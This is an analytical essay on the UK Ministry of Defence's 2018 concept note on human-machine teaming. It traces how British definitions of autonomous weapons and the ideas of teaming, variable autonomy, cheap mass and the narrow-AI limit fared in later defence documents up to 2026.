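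Cole and Wilkinson report that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement. The attack fits DCDC's doubts about using machines where civilians live, although a human operator might also have fired.

The other attack was an American strike on a school in Iran. An AI algorithm reportedly identified the target from out-of-date data, and the people overseeing it failed to notice the error. People may be better than machines at understanding context, but they cannot use this ability if they have neither current information nor time to question the target. Evidence from the field therefore supports DCDC's premise that machines are brittle more than its confidence that people will compensate for this.

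In one of its research questions, the Department of the Army's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface* calls the widespread integration of AGI a "strategic certainty" and asks how the US Army should develop leaders so that its people excel at working with machines. The question rests on the belief that human-machine teams will survive AGI, an assumption DCDC refused to make.

British defence statements have not settled the matter. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI strategy defined AI as "a family of general-purpose technologies", but a collection of narrow tools could fit that description. The ministry's leaders went much further in a 2026 open letter to staff, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, writing that models had progressed to "surpassing PhD-level intelligence" and that their capabilities were doubling every four months. They also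 promised to set out the future mix of forces "under increased automation". If they meant this literally, they should have asked whether a concept limited to narrow AI still applied. The letter does not mention AGI or the clause, and the ministry still listed the note as guidance on its website in May 2026.

Knighton said that the armed forces must update their assumptions about AI every six months. He also said that people would remain accountable for decisions about lethal force. That policy does not depend on people being better than machines at the task, so it could remain in place if the note's argument about performance failed.

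DCDC wrote the clause for the whole note, but it is more sensible to apply it to one kind of work at a time. In planning, analysis and cyber operations, AI is now close enough to general ability that the ministry should no longer rely on the 2018 deductions without fresh tests. DCDC's account of what machines do badly is still a reasonable starting point for an assault on a building, or for a decision that a small drone must make in seconds without a radio link.

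New tests would need records of how people and AI perform together. The ministry does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information, according to *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026). For that work, at least, it has no central record of how often staff catch AI's mistakes.

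## How the note defines autonomy, and how it was received

The definition of autonomy partly determines how far a machine may act without a person. In the note's lexicon, DCDC defines an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It can choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight, although a person may still be watching. An *automated* system follows fixed rules in response to sensor inputs, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do.

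DCDC took both definitions from existing doctrine. They also appear in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (JDP 0-30.2, 2017), a guide for commanders and planning staff. In that guide, the ministry warned that the wording mattered because British policy on autonomous weapons and the British interpretation of international law both depended on it (paragraph 2.1).

### A pledge that was easy to keep

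The word "understanding" makes the definition very strict. To count as autonomous, a machine would have to grasp the purpose behind an order, like a lieutenant who finds the bridge destroyed and looks for a ford. The ministry's pledge in JDP 0-30.2 not to develop such weapons therefore ruled out only weapons that the ministry thought nobody could yet build. Right after the pledge, it said that they did not exist and were "not likely to be for many years, if at all" (paragraph 2.6).

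The two definitions also leave out some systems. Nobody can predict from a list of rules what a trained image classifier will do, as the panda picture showed, but the classifier does not understand anyone's intent either. On a strict reading, a weapon that used one to pick its targets would be neither automated nor autonomous. Much of the AI that DCDC discusses in the note fits neither definition.

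The ministry had reasons for defining autonomy strictly. Manufacturers call all sorts of products autonomous, and it makes some sense to keep the word for machines with something like judgement. The ministry also promised separately that the operation of British weapons would "always be under human control" (4.18), whatever the weapons are called. But it explained little about what control requires, beyond a person setting the parameters of any automatic mode. A soldier arguably does that by choosing where to lay a mine and how sensitive to make its fuse.

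In paragraph 4.19 of JDP 0-30.2, the ministry expected whoever was legally responsible to supervise throughout long missions in complicated surroundings. Any armed system would therefore need a two-way data link with its controllers, though not necessarily a continuous one. Less than a year later, DCDC wrote in the note that a force would need less digital connectivity with AI it trusted. DCDC did not explain how to reconcile this with the earlier requirement.

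### A landmine, a ship's gun and a loitering munition

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon that can select and attack targets "without human intervention", as quoted in *Killer robots*, a briefing for the charity UNA-UK (Donaldson, Carver and Allde, 2018). Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking targets, and the definition does not require the weapon to understand anything.

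The table applies both definitions to some real weapons and one imaginary one.

| Weapon | Autonomous under the UK definition? | Autonomous under the Red Cross definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine | No | Arguable |
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | No | Yes |
| Loitering munition whose operator approves each strike | No | No |
| Loitering munition that finds and attacks targets by itself | No | Yes |
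| Imaginary drone told only to stop the enemy crossing a river | Yes, if it understands the order | Yes, if it picks its own targets |

A landmine attacks without human intervention, and its fuse detects a footstep, but it does not select between targets, so it is hard to say whether it counts as autonomous. The US Department of Defense avoids this question by excluding mines from its directive on autonomy in weapons.

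Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that defends ships against missiles. Watts explains in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, written for a House of Lords committee in April 2023, that once a crew has switched on its automatic mode, the gun can detect, track and engage missiles without immediate supervision. The ministry calls Phalanx automated. The ministry also argues that automatic fire is easier to justify in law when a person could not react in time (JDP 0-30.2, paragraph 4.15). That is a good argument for allowing Phalanx, but it doesn't affect whether the gun selects and attacks targets. A government could accept the Red Cross definition, agree that Phalanx is autonomous, and still permit it.

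Loitering munitions are the hardest weapons to classify because they differ so much. According to its manufacturer, the American Switchblade 300, which Britain has ordered, needs an operator to approve each strike, and the operator can call it off if a civilian walks into the area. The Israeli maker of the Harop advertises that the weapon "searches, finds, identifies, attacks and destroys targets". The difference may be a matter of software. Watts points out that outsiders usually cannot verify what part the operator played, so they cannot tell whether a given weapon counts as autonomous. In 2021 a United Nations panel suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions in Libya had been able to attack without a link to an operator, which the manufacturer disputes. The Red Cross definition is therefore harder to apply than the British one, under which no existing weapon is autonomous.

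Loitering munitions could also fall outside the British pledge for a more technical reason. One version of the pledge, in paragraph 4.18 of JDP 0-30.2, covers only "armed autonomous aircraft systems". A footnote in the same document excludes anything designed mainly to deliver a warhead and not to come back from the definition of an unmanned aircraft. Read strictly, this version would not cover a loitering munition, however intelligent it became. The version in paragraph 2.6 covers all weapons, so the ministry may not have intended the gap.

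The difference between the definitions could affect what Britain builds. Britain had already developed and cancelled a loitering munition, Fire Shadow, at a loss of £95 million. Burt quotes a prediction in a 2011 DCDC paper that unmanned aircraft would eventually be able to "independently locate and attack mobile targets", though probably not much before 2030. The Red Cross definition would cover such an aircraft, but the British one would do so only if the aircraft also understood intent. Enemark reached a similar conclusion about the pledge in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, where he wrote that the strict definition seemed to cover only weapons under the overall control of some very sophisticated future AI.

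### Annex A

In Annex A, DCDC keeps the official definition but explains why people who talk about autonomy so often misunderstand one another. It writes that there is no "clear, definable and universally agreed boundary" between automation and autonomy, because the judgement is subjective and depends on context. It describes three ways of using the word:

- *Tactical and technical.* A machine is autonomous if it can do its task without continuous human control. Military engineers might say this of a robot that runs for a long time, reacts well to events and needs little supervision. It can be very simple, and DCDC says that even a landmine sometimes qualifies.
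- *Ethical and legal.* Something autonomous has agency and makes independent decisions. DCDC thinks this description arguably belongs only to sentient beings, and says that no machine will qualify in the era of narrow AI. It repeats the ministry's pledge here, while accepting that Phalanx is "very highly automated".
- *Relative to a task.* A machine can have more or less autonomy in each of its functions, and people can adjust the amount.

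Suppose a drone flies itself to a village and finds a lorry, but a person decides whether it fires. An engineer might call the drone autonomous, though a lawyer might not. If autonomy is treated as relative, the drone has a lot of it in flying, some in searching and none in firing.

DCDC finds the relative sense "more useful", and its concept depends on it. In Chapter 4, DCDC calls for variable autonomy, which is a matter of degree. Under the lexicon's definition, a machine either understands intent or does not, and an operator cannot adjust how much it understands. DCDC therefore uses "autonomy" in its main chapter in a sense that its own lexicon excludes.

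The relative sense of autonomy gives a designer several things to adjust, but it is less useful to someone writing a law because it sets no minimum for human control. DCDC describes the choice as "balancing risk and efficiency", which would allow a commander in a hurry to leave nearly everything to the machine. A treaty needs a fixed rule, for example that a person must approve every target.

DCDC's argument about ethical and legal autonomy is also weak. DCDC says that machines lack such autonomy because they all "function because of some human initiation to undertake a task". But somebody would have to switch on an artificial general intelligence too, so this cannot explain why the conclusion holds only in the era of narrow AI. A simpler reason to deny that machines have legal autonomy is that the law of war places its duties on people.

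The official definition may also become easier to meet. DCDC expected more capable AI to respond to "more abstract, higher level commands" (closing deductions, paragraph 6), which is close to the lexicon's "higher-level intent and direction". The general-purpose models of 2026 can already take a broad instruction and choose how to carry it out. People can reasonably dispute whether these models understand the instruction, but a weapon controlled by one could much more plausibly be called autonomous, in the British sense, than any weapon of 2018.

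### The Lords ask for a new definition

The House of Lords committee on AI had criticised the definition a month before the note came out, in a report of 16 April 2018 that called it "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. The committee thought the difference limited Britain's part in international debates and made a common definition harder to reach. It wanted a panel of military and AI experts to write a new definition within eight months, in line with the rest of the world's. SCL's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article for technology lawyers, quotes the committee's fear of "an ill-considered drift into increasingly autonomous weaponry".

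The ministry refused almost at once. *Autonomous Weapons* (Parallel Parliament, 2018) records that it told a member of Parliament on 1 May that it had "no plans to change the definition". The UK Government used the same words in its formal reply to the committee in June, explaining that experts at the United Nations weapons talks in Geneva had not yet agreed on a definition. This was a poor answer, because the committee had just complained that the British definition made agreement harder.

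DCDC published the note between the two refusals. In June the government could have cited Annex A as a sign that its thinking was developing, but it did not mention the annex in its paragraph on autonomous weapons. This is probably because Annex A was the work of concept writers and did not reflect any decision to change policy.

### Who read the note, and for what

The campaign group Article 36 read the annex more hopefully. Its *Shifting definitions* (July 2018) describes the annex as a "subtle" and welcome shift. In the group's reading, DCDC had treated the official definition as the product of one way of thinking, suited to ethical and legal debate, and had offered a more practical alternative. The group added that DCDC had not rejected or replaced the official definition.

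Article 36 thought pressure from campaigners and Parliament had probably brought about the change, and gave most credit to the Lords committee. The committee's influence is doubtful, because DCDC published the note only 32 days after the committee reported, and the ministry rejected the committee's recommendation in between. Earlier criticism is a more plausible influence.

Part of the change had already appeared in JDP 0-30.2, where the ministry acknowledged that other countries often defined autonomy very differently. Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* welcomed this at the time. The new element in Annex A was the preference for treating autonomy as a matter of degree, which Article 36 saw as an opening to discuss how much human control is necessary. This is a generous reading, since DCDC wrote about efficiency as well as risk and did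 not suggest that any amount of control was necessary.

Article 36's practical advice was better than its reading of the annex. The Lords committee wanted a new definition by December, and Burt also wanted it to match other countries'. Article 36 advised Britain not to rush into one. It asked the government instead to say what a person must control when choosing targets and applying force to them, and to support treaty negotiations. Rules on human control, like those Moyes of Article 36 later put to the Lords, could cover both Phalanx and a loitering munition without settling which of them is autonomous.

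Other campaigners were still criticising the 2017 doctrine. In September 2018, Donaldson and colleagues wrote that its definition effectively gave "the green light for a highly controversial degree of autonomy", but did not mention the note. In November, Burt reported the charge that the definition was a "sleight of hand". He also doubted that human-machine teaming would remove the risks of autonomous weapons, and thought it could sometimes add complexity and new scope for error. The Patriot accidents he describes support this objection to DCDC's central argument.

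The note made less impression elsewhere. Journalists picked out the proposed register of experts. NATO's HFM-300 symposium, a research meeting on teams of people and autonomous systems, used the note as an epigraph, and the 2025 review by Patel and colleagues echoed its first sentence. These borrowings show that specialists knew the note and liked its main idea, but not that they had tested its reasoning. King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* also treats autonomy as "a question of degree", but the idea is common enough that it may not have come from the note.

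Few reactions to the note are on public record. Article 36's short paper appears to be the most detailed reading from 2018, and it covers only a two-page annex. Detailed published criticism of chapters 3 and 4 is hard to find, whether from soldiers or academics. Officers may have debated those chapters at staff colleges or inside the ministry, but little of that is public.

### From a strict definition to none

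Article 36 soon got part of what it wanted. At the Geneva talks in August 2018, Britain circulated a paper that sought agreement on the elements of human control that weapons require. Donaldson and colleagues found the paper useful and thought it might indicate "a positive softening" of British opposition to international action. But they also report that Britain said at the same meeting that it was "not prepared to move to a negotiating mandate". Most states there wanted to start negotiating new law, but a handful with advanced weapons blocked it.

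In November 2018 Lord Browne supported the call to change the definition, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018). The committee's eight-month deadline passed in December without a new definition. When a member of the Lords later asked what representations the government had received about the definition, the government again replied that the experts in Geneva had not agreed, according to Parallel Parliament.

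The UK Ministry of Defence later withdrew JDP 0-30.2, which had explained what its promise not to develop armed autonomous aircraft meant. The ministry lists a broader publication, *UK Air Power*, as the replacement. In April 2023, Watts was already describing JDP 0-30.2 as withdrawn. He also reported that *UK Air Power*, as updated in November 2022, still contained the promise.

Watts wanted Britain to adopt something close to the American definition, which covers a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition is similar to the Red Cross's, and adopting it would have brought Britain into line with its closest ally. He warned that the separate American requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" is vague enough to be interpreted loosely. Adopting the definition would have settled which weapons the rules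 covered but left open how much control people must have over them.

A House of Lords committee had complained in 2018 that the definition was wrong. In December 2023 a second Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*. The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* quotes its conclusion that the lack of an operational definition made it harder for Britain to form "meaningful policy" on autonomous weapons. The committee also asked for human control at every stage of a weapon's life, from design to use, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024). Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023) reports that the committee found it "surprising" that the government wanted to confine discussion to the Geneva experts, who had achieved nothing substantive in a year.

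The House of Lords debated the report in April 2024. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the 2018 committee, argued that the new committee had shown that a working definition was possible, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report* (2024). The minister's fear that irresponsible states could exploit a definition is more reasonable about a treaty than about a ministry's own rules. The US Department of Defense has had a definition of autonomous weapons since 2012 and has continued to develop them.

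The ministry had meanwhile begun to describe these weapons by what they do, as its critics wanted, while avoiding the word "autonomous". A witness told the second Lords committee that the government had been "visibly uncomfortable" with the term "autonomous weapons systems", according to a parliamentary transcript. The witness welcomed the wording of the ministry's 2022 policy, which instead asks for human involvement in weapons that "identify, select and attack targets". The Red Cross uses almost the same verbs. Article 36 was broadly right in 2018 about the direction of British thinking, though nothing public shows that Annex A helped cause the change.

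The word "autonomous" came back into official use. In June 2025 Luke Pollard, the armed forces minister, told Parliament in answer to a question about autonomous weapons that Britain would use networks of "crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems", according to Westminster Brief's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Under the note's definition, most of the systems he called autonomous would probably count as automated.

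## What later UK defence documents kept and dropped

The Ministry of Defence kept using the phrase "human-machine teaming" after 2018, but that alone is weak evidence that anyone was drawing on the note. Researchers had been comparing human and machine strengths since at least 1951, so officials could reach the note's conclusions without having read it. A citation is better evidence, though some documents cite the note only in passing.

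### Who cites the note

In November 2020, DCDC listed *Human-Machine Teaming* among ten publications that underpin *Multi-Domain Integration* (Joint Concept Note 1/20), the UK Ministry of Defence's concept for combining action at sea, on land, in the air, in space, and in computer networks and the radio spectrum. But that document's paragraphs on commanding with machines (4.9 and 4.10) do not refer to *Human-Machine Teaming*.

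In January 2022 the British Army published its approach to robotics and autonomous systems under the subtitle *Generating Human-Machine Teams*, and thanked DCDC among others for comments. Its glossary credits the definition of a human-machine team to the note, but the wording comes almost exactly from the note's web page. The entry describes a publication that "articulates the challenges and opportunities" of AI and robots, and doesn't say what a team is. The glossary also credits the note with a definition of information advantage, which was the subject of DCDC's next concept note, JCN 2/18. The Army called the glossary a draft, and its compiler had probably not read the note closely.

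The most important citation of the note is in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a policy paper that the UK Ministry of Defence published in June 2022 to accompany its AI strategy. The paper made human-machine teaming the ministry's "default approach to AI adoption", and its footnote to the phrase "Human-Machine Teaming" cites only the note.

In their 2024 information note for DCDC on how people and machines decide together, Walker and Smeddle called teaming "inevitable, necessary, and desirable". None of their more than fifty footnotes cites JCN 1/18, although DCDC published both documents. They write that people are better at improvising, exercising judgement and reasoning inductively, while machines are better at speed, repetition and deduction. This resembles chapter 4 of JCN 1/18, but they took it from a 2002 article by Hoffman and colleagues, whose wording is very close to the Fitts list.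 The two documents are therefore probably similar here because they share an earlier source.

DCDC had promised to follow Walker and Smeddle's series with a full concept note on command and control, due in late 2024 according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Command and control in the future* (2024). The ministry published it in September 2025 as *Developing Command and Control*, or the command concept for short. The ministry again listed JCN 1/18 among the publications underneath the command concept, next to Walker and Smeddle's paper.

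In June 2026 the ministry's leaders wrote their open letter to staff about AI without using the phrase "human-machine teaming" at all.

The table compares what these six documents do with five of the note's ideas.

| Document | Source of advantage | Variable autonomy | Cheap mass | Experiments | Narrow-AI limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Domain Integration, 2020 | Integrating all domains, with allies and other departments | Human control matched to the task | Britain cannot outnumber its adversaries | Essential, with a review due in a year | None |
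| Army robotics approach, 2022 | Human-machine teams | Level depends on setting and mission | Central | Central | People stay central until machines comprehend more |
| Policy paper, 2022 | Teaming gives the "best outcomes" | Decided case by case | Outside its subject | Rigorous testing | None in the passage on teaming |
| Walker and Smeddle, 2024 | Teaming needed to cope with speed and data | A sliding scale from person to machine | Outside their subject | Continuous testing | Machines learn without understanding until AGI |
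| Command concept, 2025 | People and AI in an integrated force | Mostly a matter of who holds authority | Dispersed crewed and uncrewed forces | Exercises, with a plan to follow | An end date of about 2030 instead |
| Leaders' letter, 2026 | Adopting AI faster than adversaries | Not discussed | Swarms | Encouraged for all staff | None |

### Where advantage comes from

The Army stayed closest to the note. Its central idea was to gain "operational advantage" by putting robots into human-machine teams, which would add mass and tempo and reduce risk. It wrote that technology alone would never transform warfare. As evidence, it compared the British tanks of 1916, which supported infantry in the existing style of fighting, with the German tanks of 1939, whose commanders had invented a new one. DCDC had made the same argument about algorithms in the note. In its later approach to AI, the British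 Army (2023) called its people its most important strategic asset and wrote that they, combined with the right technology, "will ensure decision advantage", a stronger claim than DCDC's "more likely".

The Army's other historical example fits the note less well. In the autumn of 2020 Azerbaijan fought Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh with drones, loitering munitions and precision weapons. By the Army's account, the Azerbaijanis defeated "better trained Armenian forces in established defensive positions". DCDC had expected machines to favour the defender in each fight, but here the better-equipped attacker won. The Army adds that Azerbaijan drew on ten years of Turkish and Israeli experience with such weapons, so skill in using them may have mattered as well as equipment. Even so, the note's conclusion has little support where, as here, the two sides are not similarly equipped.

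DCDC had already changed the emphasis in *Multi-Domain Integration*, where it argued that Britain could not realistically acquire more formations and platforms than its adversaries, and should therefore widen the range of things it could do and time them to reinforce one another (1.13). In 2018 DCDC had sought quality in the force as a whole rather than in individual platforms, and two years later it extended this to include allies, companies and other government departments. People and machines became one part of the command system that coordinates them all. DCDC still believed that human guile and judgement "will remain the basis for military success" (4.9).

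It also improved on the note's account of speed. The note follows one OODA loop from observation to action. In 2020 DCDC called it "a fallacy" to think of an adversary as having a single loop, because commanders at every level run their own and some take much longer than others (3.41). It also warned that acting as fast as possible can defeat the purpose (3.42). If a strike is meant to persuade a government to withdraw its troops, a second strike an hour later may come before that government has had time to respond. A cornered enemy may have few options left except its most destructive weapons. DCDC also recognised that a side with much better information technology gives its opponent a reason to strike first (4.31), a danger it had not discussed in the note.

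The 2025 Strategic Defence Review, as the ministry summarises it in the command concept, states that lethality now comes from data networks linking crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems. These networks include people, but the claim is about the links, and a force could have excellent links yet poor teamwork among the people and machines using them.

The leaders' letter of 2026 departs furthest from the note. In it, the UK Ministry of Defence told staff that Defence must "adopt and exploit AI faster than our adversaries" or lose its advantage. If the fastest adopter gets the best algorithm, this comes close to the view DCDC rejected in 2018, that the side with the best algorithm wins. The leaders did add that AI would bring benefits only with changes to processes, culture and behaviour, and DCDC would have agreed. The letter was also meant to get a large department moving, so it is weak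 evidence of how the leaders thought wars are won. It does not mention teams, which shows that teaming was no longer the obvious way to promote AI to the ministry's staff, but not that anyone had decided against the idea.

### A way to win becomes an assurance

The change between 2018 and 2022 is clearest in the wording.

| | The note, 2018 | Policy paper, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Advantage lies "more likely with the most effective human-machine team" | Teaming "delivers the best outcomes" |
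| Compared with | A force that has a newer or more expensive algorithm | Other ways of using AI, especially more autonomous ones |
| Who has to be convinced | People who plan and equip future forces | Those people, and anyone worried about AI in defence |
| Standing | The conclusion of a concept | The default for the whole ministry |

The 2022 claim doesn't mention an opponent, whereas the 2018 claim was about beating one. Just before making the 2022 claim, the ministry refers to "concerns about the ethics and risks of delegating certain decisions to AI" and denies that more autonomy necessarily means more capability. It then gives four reasons for preferring teams: overall effectiveness, good use of resources, ease of integration, and ease of dealing with problems that arise. Only effectiveness has much to do with winning. By 2022, the ministry was presenting teaming as a way to use AI responsibly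 as well as a way to fight well.

The two answers can differ. Suppose a program working alone finds 96 of 100 practice mines, while the same program with an operator finds 94, because the operator sometimes wrongly overrules it. But the operator notices within an hour when an unfamiliar seabed starts to cause the program to make mistakes. If the only test is how many mines the navy finds in ordinary conditions, the program should work alone. Under the 2022 policy, the ministry could still reasonably keep the operator because problems would be easier to deal with. Evidence for that benefit would not show that teams find more mines.

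The ministry did not offer evidence of either kind for "best outcomes". Its footnote may be there only to explain the term. If it is meant to support the claim, a policy for the whole ministry is based on a chess tournament and two friendly-fire accidents, the note's main public evidence. The ministry also dropped DCDC's qualifier "more likely" and its condition that the team be effective. Judging by the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues later reviewed, the stronger wording was a mistake, at least for decisions in which the AI is already better than the person.

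The policy gives less assurance than it might seem to, because the ministry requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that choose and attack targets but adds that this could mean setting a system's limits in advance. Its example is a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the defences may have to open fire faster than a person could react. This allowance is sensible, and DCDC had made similar ones, but the policy leaves unclear whether a crew that sets the limits and then waits is part of a human-machine team or an exception to the default. It would be an exception under the stricter definition by Kaushal and colleagues, in which person and machine each change what the other does.

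The UK Ministry of Defence kept military advantage as a goal. In the foreword to its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), ministers called for ambition in pursuing "strategic and operational advantage through AI", but also for upholding society's values and "demonstrating trustworthiness". The ministry aimed to be the world's most "effective, efficient, trusted and influential" defence organisation for its size. The policy paper compares AI to electricity. Planners of a big new system begin with what they want it to do, and engineers make the wiring safe later. The ministry likewise wanted safety to come from its processes rather than from limits it set on itself at the start.

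The note also already contained the material for the assurance. In chapter 4 DCDC asked for testing, human accountability and protection against "the illusion of a human made decision" (4.19). It suggested that a state might find it hard to justify not using a weapon that obeyed the law better than people do (4.22), and in 2022 the ministry wrote that it "might be unethical not to use AI" in some cases. But DCDC had treated trust as something a force needs before it can use a good team, while the ministry began to present the team as a reason for trust.

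### Rules and officers for dependable AI

Later documents turned the assurance into rules and guidance. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) explains that the ministry published JSP 936, on dependable AI, in 2024 to give more detailed directives on responsible AI after the five ethical principles of 2022. A Joint Service Publication sets rules and guidance for the whole of Defence, so it binds people in a way that a concept note cannot. The ministry's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* cites the strategy and the policy paper in its opening. These citations link it to the note only indirectly, through the policy paper's footnote.

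Its subject is closest to what DCDC wrote about assurance, and much further from the argument about who wins. The UK Ministry of Defence describes a "dual mission" of adopting advanced AI while keeping to its principles for AI and to the law. Each part of the ministry now has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must make sure that part has suitable processes and can show how it has dealt with the principles. A unit could satisfy this officer with complete paperwork and still have a human-machine team that performs worse than the software alone, and somebody would have to measure both to find out.

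In its 2025 command concept, the ministry wants people to remain "at the heart" of command for three reasons: to contribute judgement, to maintain ethical boundaries, and to keep things going when the technology fails (2.5). The first reason is about winning and the second is about responsibility, while the third repeats the concern about brittle machines in the 2018 note. The ministry considered military decision-making by autonomous systems alone an unlikely and unwanted legal outcome (4.21).

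In the note, people mostly oversee machines, but one tool proposed in 2025 would check people's reasoning. It would listen to a planning meeting, convert the speech to text, record the reasons for each decision and point out inconsistencies (4.19). It could also bring up any law or policy that applied. If a planner assumed at ten o'clock that a bridge was intact and at noon that the enemy could not cross the river, the software could interrupt to point out the contradiction. This is a good use of software because it doesn't tire, and people would still make the decisions. The ministry based the idea on Dstl research suggesting that such tools "could be plausibly created", which is weaker evidence than a working tool. Staff might also start arguing for the record, or stop thinking aloud, once they knew that software was listening.

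### The phrase enters procurement

In 2022 a procurement framework also took the name Human Machine Teaming. A framework agreement fixes the main terms with a group of suppliers in advance so that a buyer can place later orders more quickly, which suits technology that changes every few months. The Army similarly proposed in its robotics approach to buy in repeated small steps, guided by several years of experiments, and to shift from specially built hardware to software already on the market.

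A ministry could buy a lot of equipment under contracts labelled "teaming" and still have few teams in the sense DCDC meant. A company can sell the robots, software, control screens and some training, but the force itself has to decide who may take over whose drone, practise doing it and learn when to distrust the software. DCDC expected an opponent to find these parts hardest to copy.

The Army had already broadened the meaning to cover three kinds of team, which would follow one another as technology and trust improved. In an "enhanced" team, soldiers use machines as tools alongside the existing force. In an "integrated" team, people and machines each do part of a job that the Army has designed around both of them. In a "supervised" team, the machines outperform the people, who only supervise. DCDC had the integrated team in mind. An enhanced team might be a platoon with a robot that carries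 its ammunition, which is useful but hardly a new source of advantage. A supervised team has the weakness DCDC warned about in 4.4, because people are left watching a machine that is better than they are.

Industry tends to use the phrase to reassure. The defence company Thales calls trust the cornerstone of human-machine teaming and writes that operators "need to feel in control, even when machines act autonomously". Like the note, it mentions skill fade and the danger of relying too much on automation. But an operator whose screen shows a large red "abort" button may feel in control of a missile that is already too close to its target to stop. DCDC's warning about illusory decisions applies to that kind of design.

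By the mid-2020s, the phrase "human-machine teaming" had at least three uses: a theory of military advantage, a promise about human responsibility, and a label for things to buy. These uses overlap, and an official could switch between them within a paragraph without noticing.

### Who adjusts the autonomy, and when

All the longer documents accept that autonomy comes in degrees, the view DCDC preferred in Annex A. The Army kept the official definition of an automated system but adopted Dstl's definition of autonomy as a system's ability to determine its own course of action. Dstl's definition dropped the old requirement that an autonomous machine understand intent.

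The later documents kept much less of the idea that somebody should be able to change a machine's level of autonomy *during* a task. In the note, an operator takes over a drone as it nears a school and releases it afterwards. The Army wrote that the level would depend on how complex the surroundings and the mission were, and on how far the machine was from human control. It wanted to design the right level into each stage of a system. Under the ministry's policy paper, the degree of autonomy is decided "on a case-by-case basis". Both approaches could mean that engineers choose the level years before the drone flies and the operator cannot adjust it.

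Of the later documents, *Multi-Domain Integration* is closest to JCN 1/18 and applies variable autonomy at the scale of a headquarters. DCDC proposed specialist coordinators who would adjust levels of automation as conditions changed (A.5). A headquarters would let machines do more in simple, fast situations and tighten human control where emotion, law or ethics complicated matters (4.20, 4.21).

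DCDC seems to have changed its mind about communications links. In the note, it expected a force to need less of a digital link to AI that it trusted. In 2020 it wrote that the most automated style of command would need more secure and reliable communications, because people would be handing part of the job to machines (4.20). The two claims can both be true of different systems, but DCDC did not draw that distinction in either paper. A drone that can finish its task alone needs little contact with anyone, while a headquarters whose software combines reports from hundreds of sensors stops working properly if the reports stop arriving or an enemy alters them.

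Walker and Smeddle describe a scale that runs from decisions by people alone to decisions by machines alone. Time, risk, law, information and trust affect where a decision should fall on it. They expect trust to grow as machines prove accurate, "inevitably leading to increased autonomy", but add that errors can easily destroy that trust. This suggests a gradual shift towards autonomy more than a setting that an operator can adjust in either direction. The command concept mostly varies the authority of people and organisations instead. It proposes a cycle called ADAPT (assess, diagnose, approach, project, tune), because the ministry judged that the OODA loop suited situations with predictable causes and effects better than truly complex ones (4.15, 4.16).

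### Cheap mass and the experiments to test it

The Army's vision of 2035 matched DCDC's advice to combine a few capable platforms with many cheap ones. In it, fewer soldiers serve in the most dangerous places, there are more "small, cheaper and plentiful platforms", and expensive crewed vehicles increasingly depend on robots to survive. The Army called this "metal before flesh". It planned to equip a light brigade with robots by 2025, build them into brigades by 2030 and spread them through a whole division by 2035. The note may have influenced these plans, but the war in Nagorno-Karabakh also did, and the Army used that war to make its case.

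The same idea was official policy by 2025, when the ministry, crediting the Strategic Defence Review, described forces as a dispersed mix of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems that come together only when they need to strike (2.6). In 2026 it set up a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID) and made swarms one of its four areas of work. The others are combining intelligence, automating plans, and understanding the electromagnetic environment when an enemy is interfering with it. By then the war in Ukraine had provided much stronger evidence for the value of cheap drones than any concept note could, so the ministry's agreement with DCDC is weak evidence of DCDC's influence.

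The later documents also kept experimentation, at least as an intention. DCDC wanted the ideas in *Multi-Domain Integration* tested and formally reviewed within twelve months. The Army admitted that the advantages it described were "illustrative" and promised to test and measure them. Under its plan, soldiers in the field report back, developers change the equipment and soldiers try it again, in a repeated cycle. This is close to DCDC's wish for people and machines to develop together (4.15). The leaders' letter promises AI in every major exercise, a structured way of recording the lessons, and a route for taking successful local experiments into wider use.

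Exercises like these will answer DCDC's question of how to divide work between soldiers and robots only if they are designed to test it. Showing that a brigade with robots beats one without would not be enough. A more useful trial would have the same brigade repeat the same exercise several times with the same robots, changing only how much the robots decide for themselves. This would cost more and take longer, and the result could not be presented as a success for new equipment.

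### What happened to the narrow-AI limit

Of the five ideas, DCDC's warning that its conclusions would lapse as AGI approached fared worst. In *Multi-Domain Integration*, DCDC omitted the warning and wrote that human input "will endure", without making this depend on the state of AI. The ministry's policy paper made teaming the default without naming any development that would lead it to reconsider.

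The 2022 strategy did look further ahead in another way, by promising to consider "extreme and even existential risks". The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that commented on earlier drafts, welcomed this promise. It is compatible with DCDC's limit but does not replace it, because a government can worry that very advanced AI might be dangerous without asking whether its ideas about teamwork depend on AI being weak.

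The Army kept a version of the limit in one sentence, which puts people "at the heart" of every team until AI lets machines comprehend more broadly. It also sketched what would happen after that, which DCDC had declined to do. Machines would take on more, people would supervise, and the third kind of team would become normal.

Walker and Smeddle mention AGI by name but attach a different condition to it. They write that machines will learn without understanding until AGI arrives, and they discuss the view that real understanding needs something like consciousness. DCDC's limit was about what machines can do, so a program that planned supply routes better than any officer would be a problem for the note whether or not it understood anything. A limit based on understanding could stay in place long after the military argument had failed, because there is no agreed test for understanding.

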